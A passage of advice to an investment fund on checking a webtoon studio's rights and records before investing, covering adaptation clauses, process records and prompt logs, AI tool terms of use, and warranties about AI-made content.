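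The fund should read the writer's contract first. If it doesn't mention adaptation, the studio may have no rights to sell to a drama producer, whether a person or an AI drew the backgrounds. The fund should then check the records of how people made the work. KOMCA's short-lived rules recommended that songwriters keep project files, revision histories and prompt logs. A webtoon studio can keep similar records with little effort while it is working, but reconstructing them three years later, when the artist has left and the AI tool no longer exists, could be impossible.

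The fund should also ask for a copy of each AI tool's terms from the date the studio used it, since suppliers change their terms. The terms should allow commercial use and state who pays if a third party sues. Finally, the investment contract can require the studio to promise that its list of AI-made parts is complete, and to pay compensation if it isn't. The studio may not have enough money to pay, so this promise works better as a supplement to the files.
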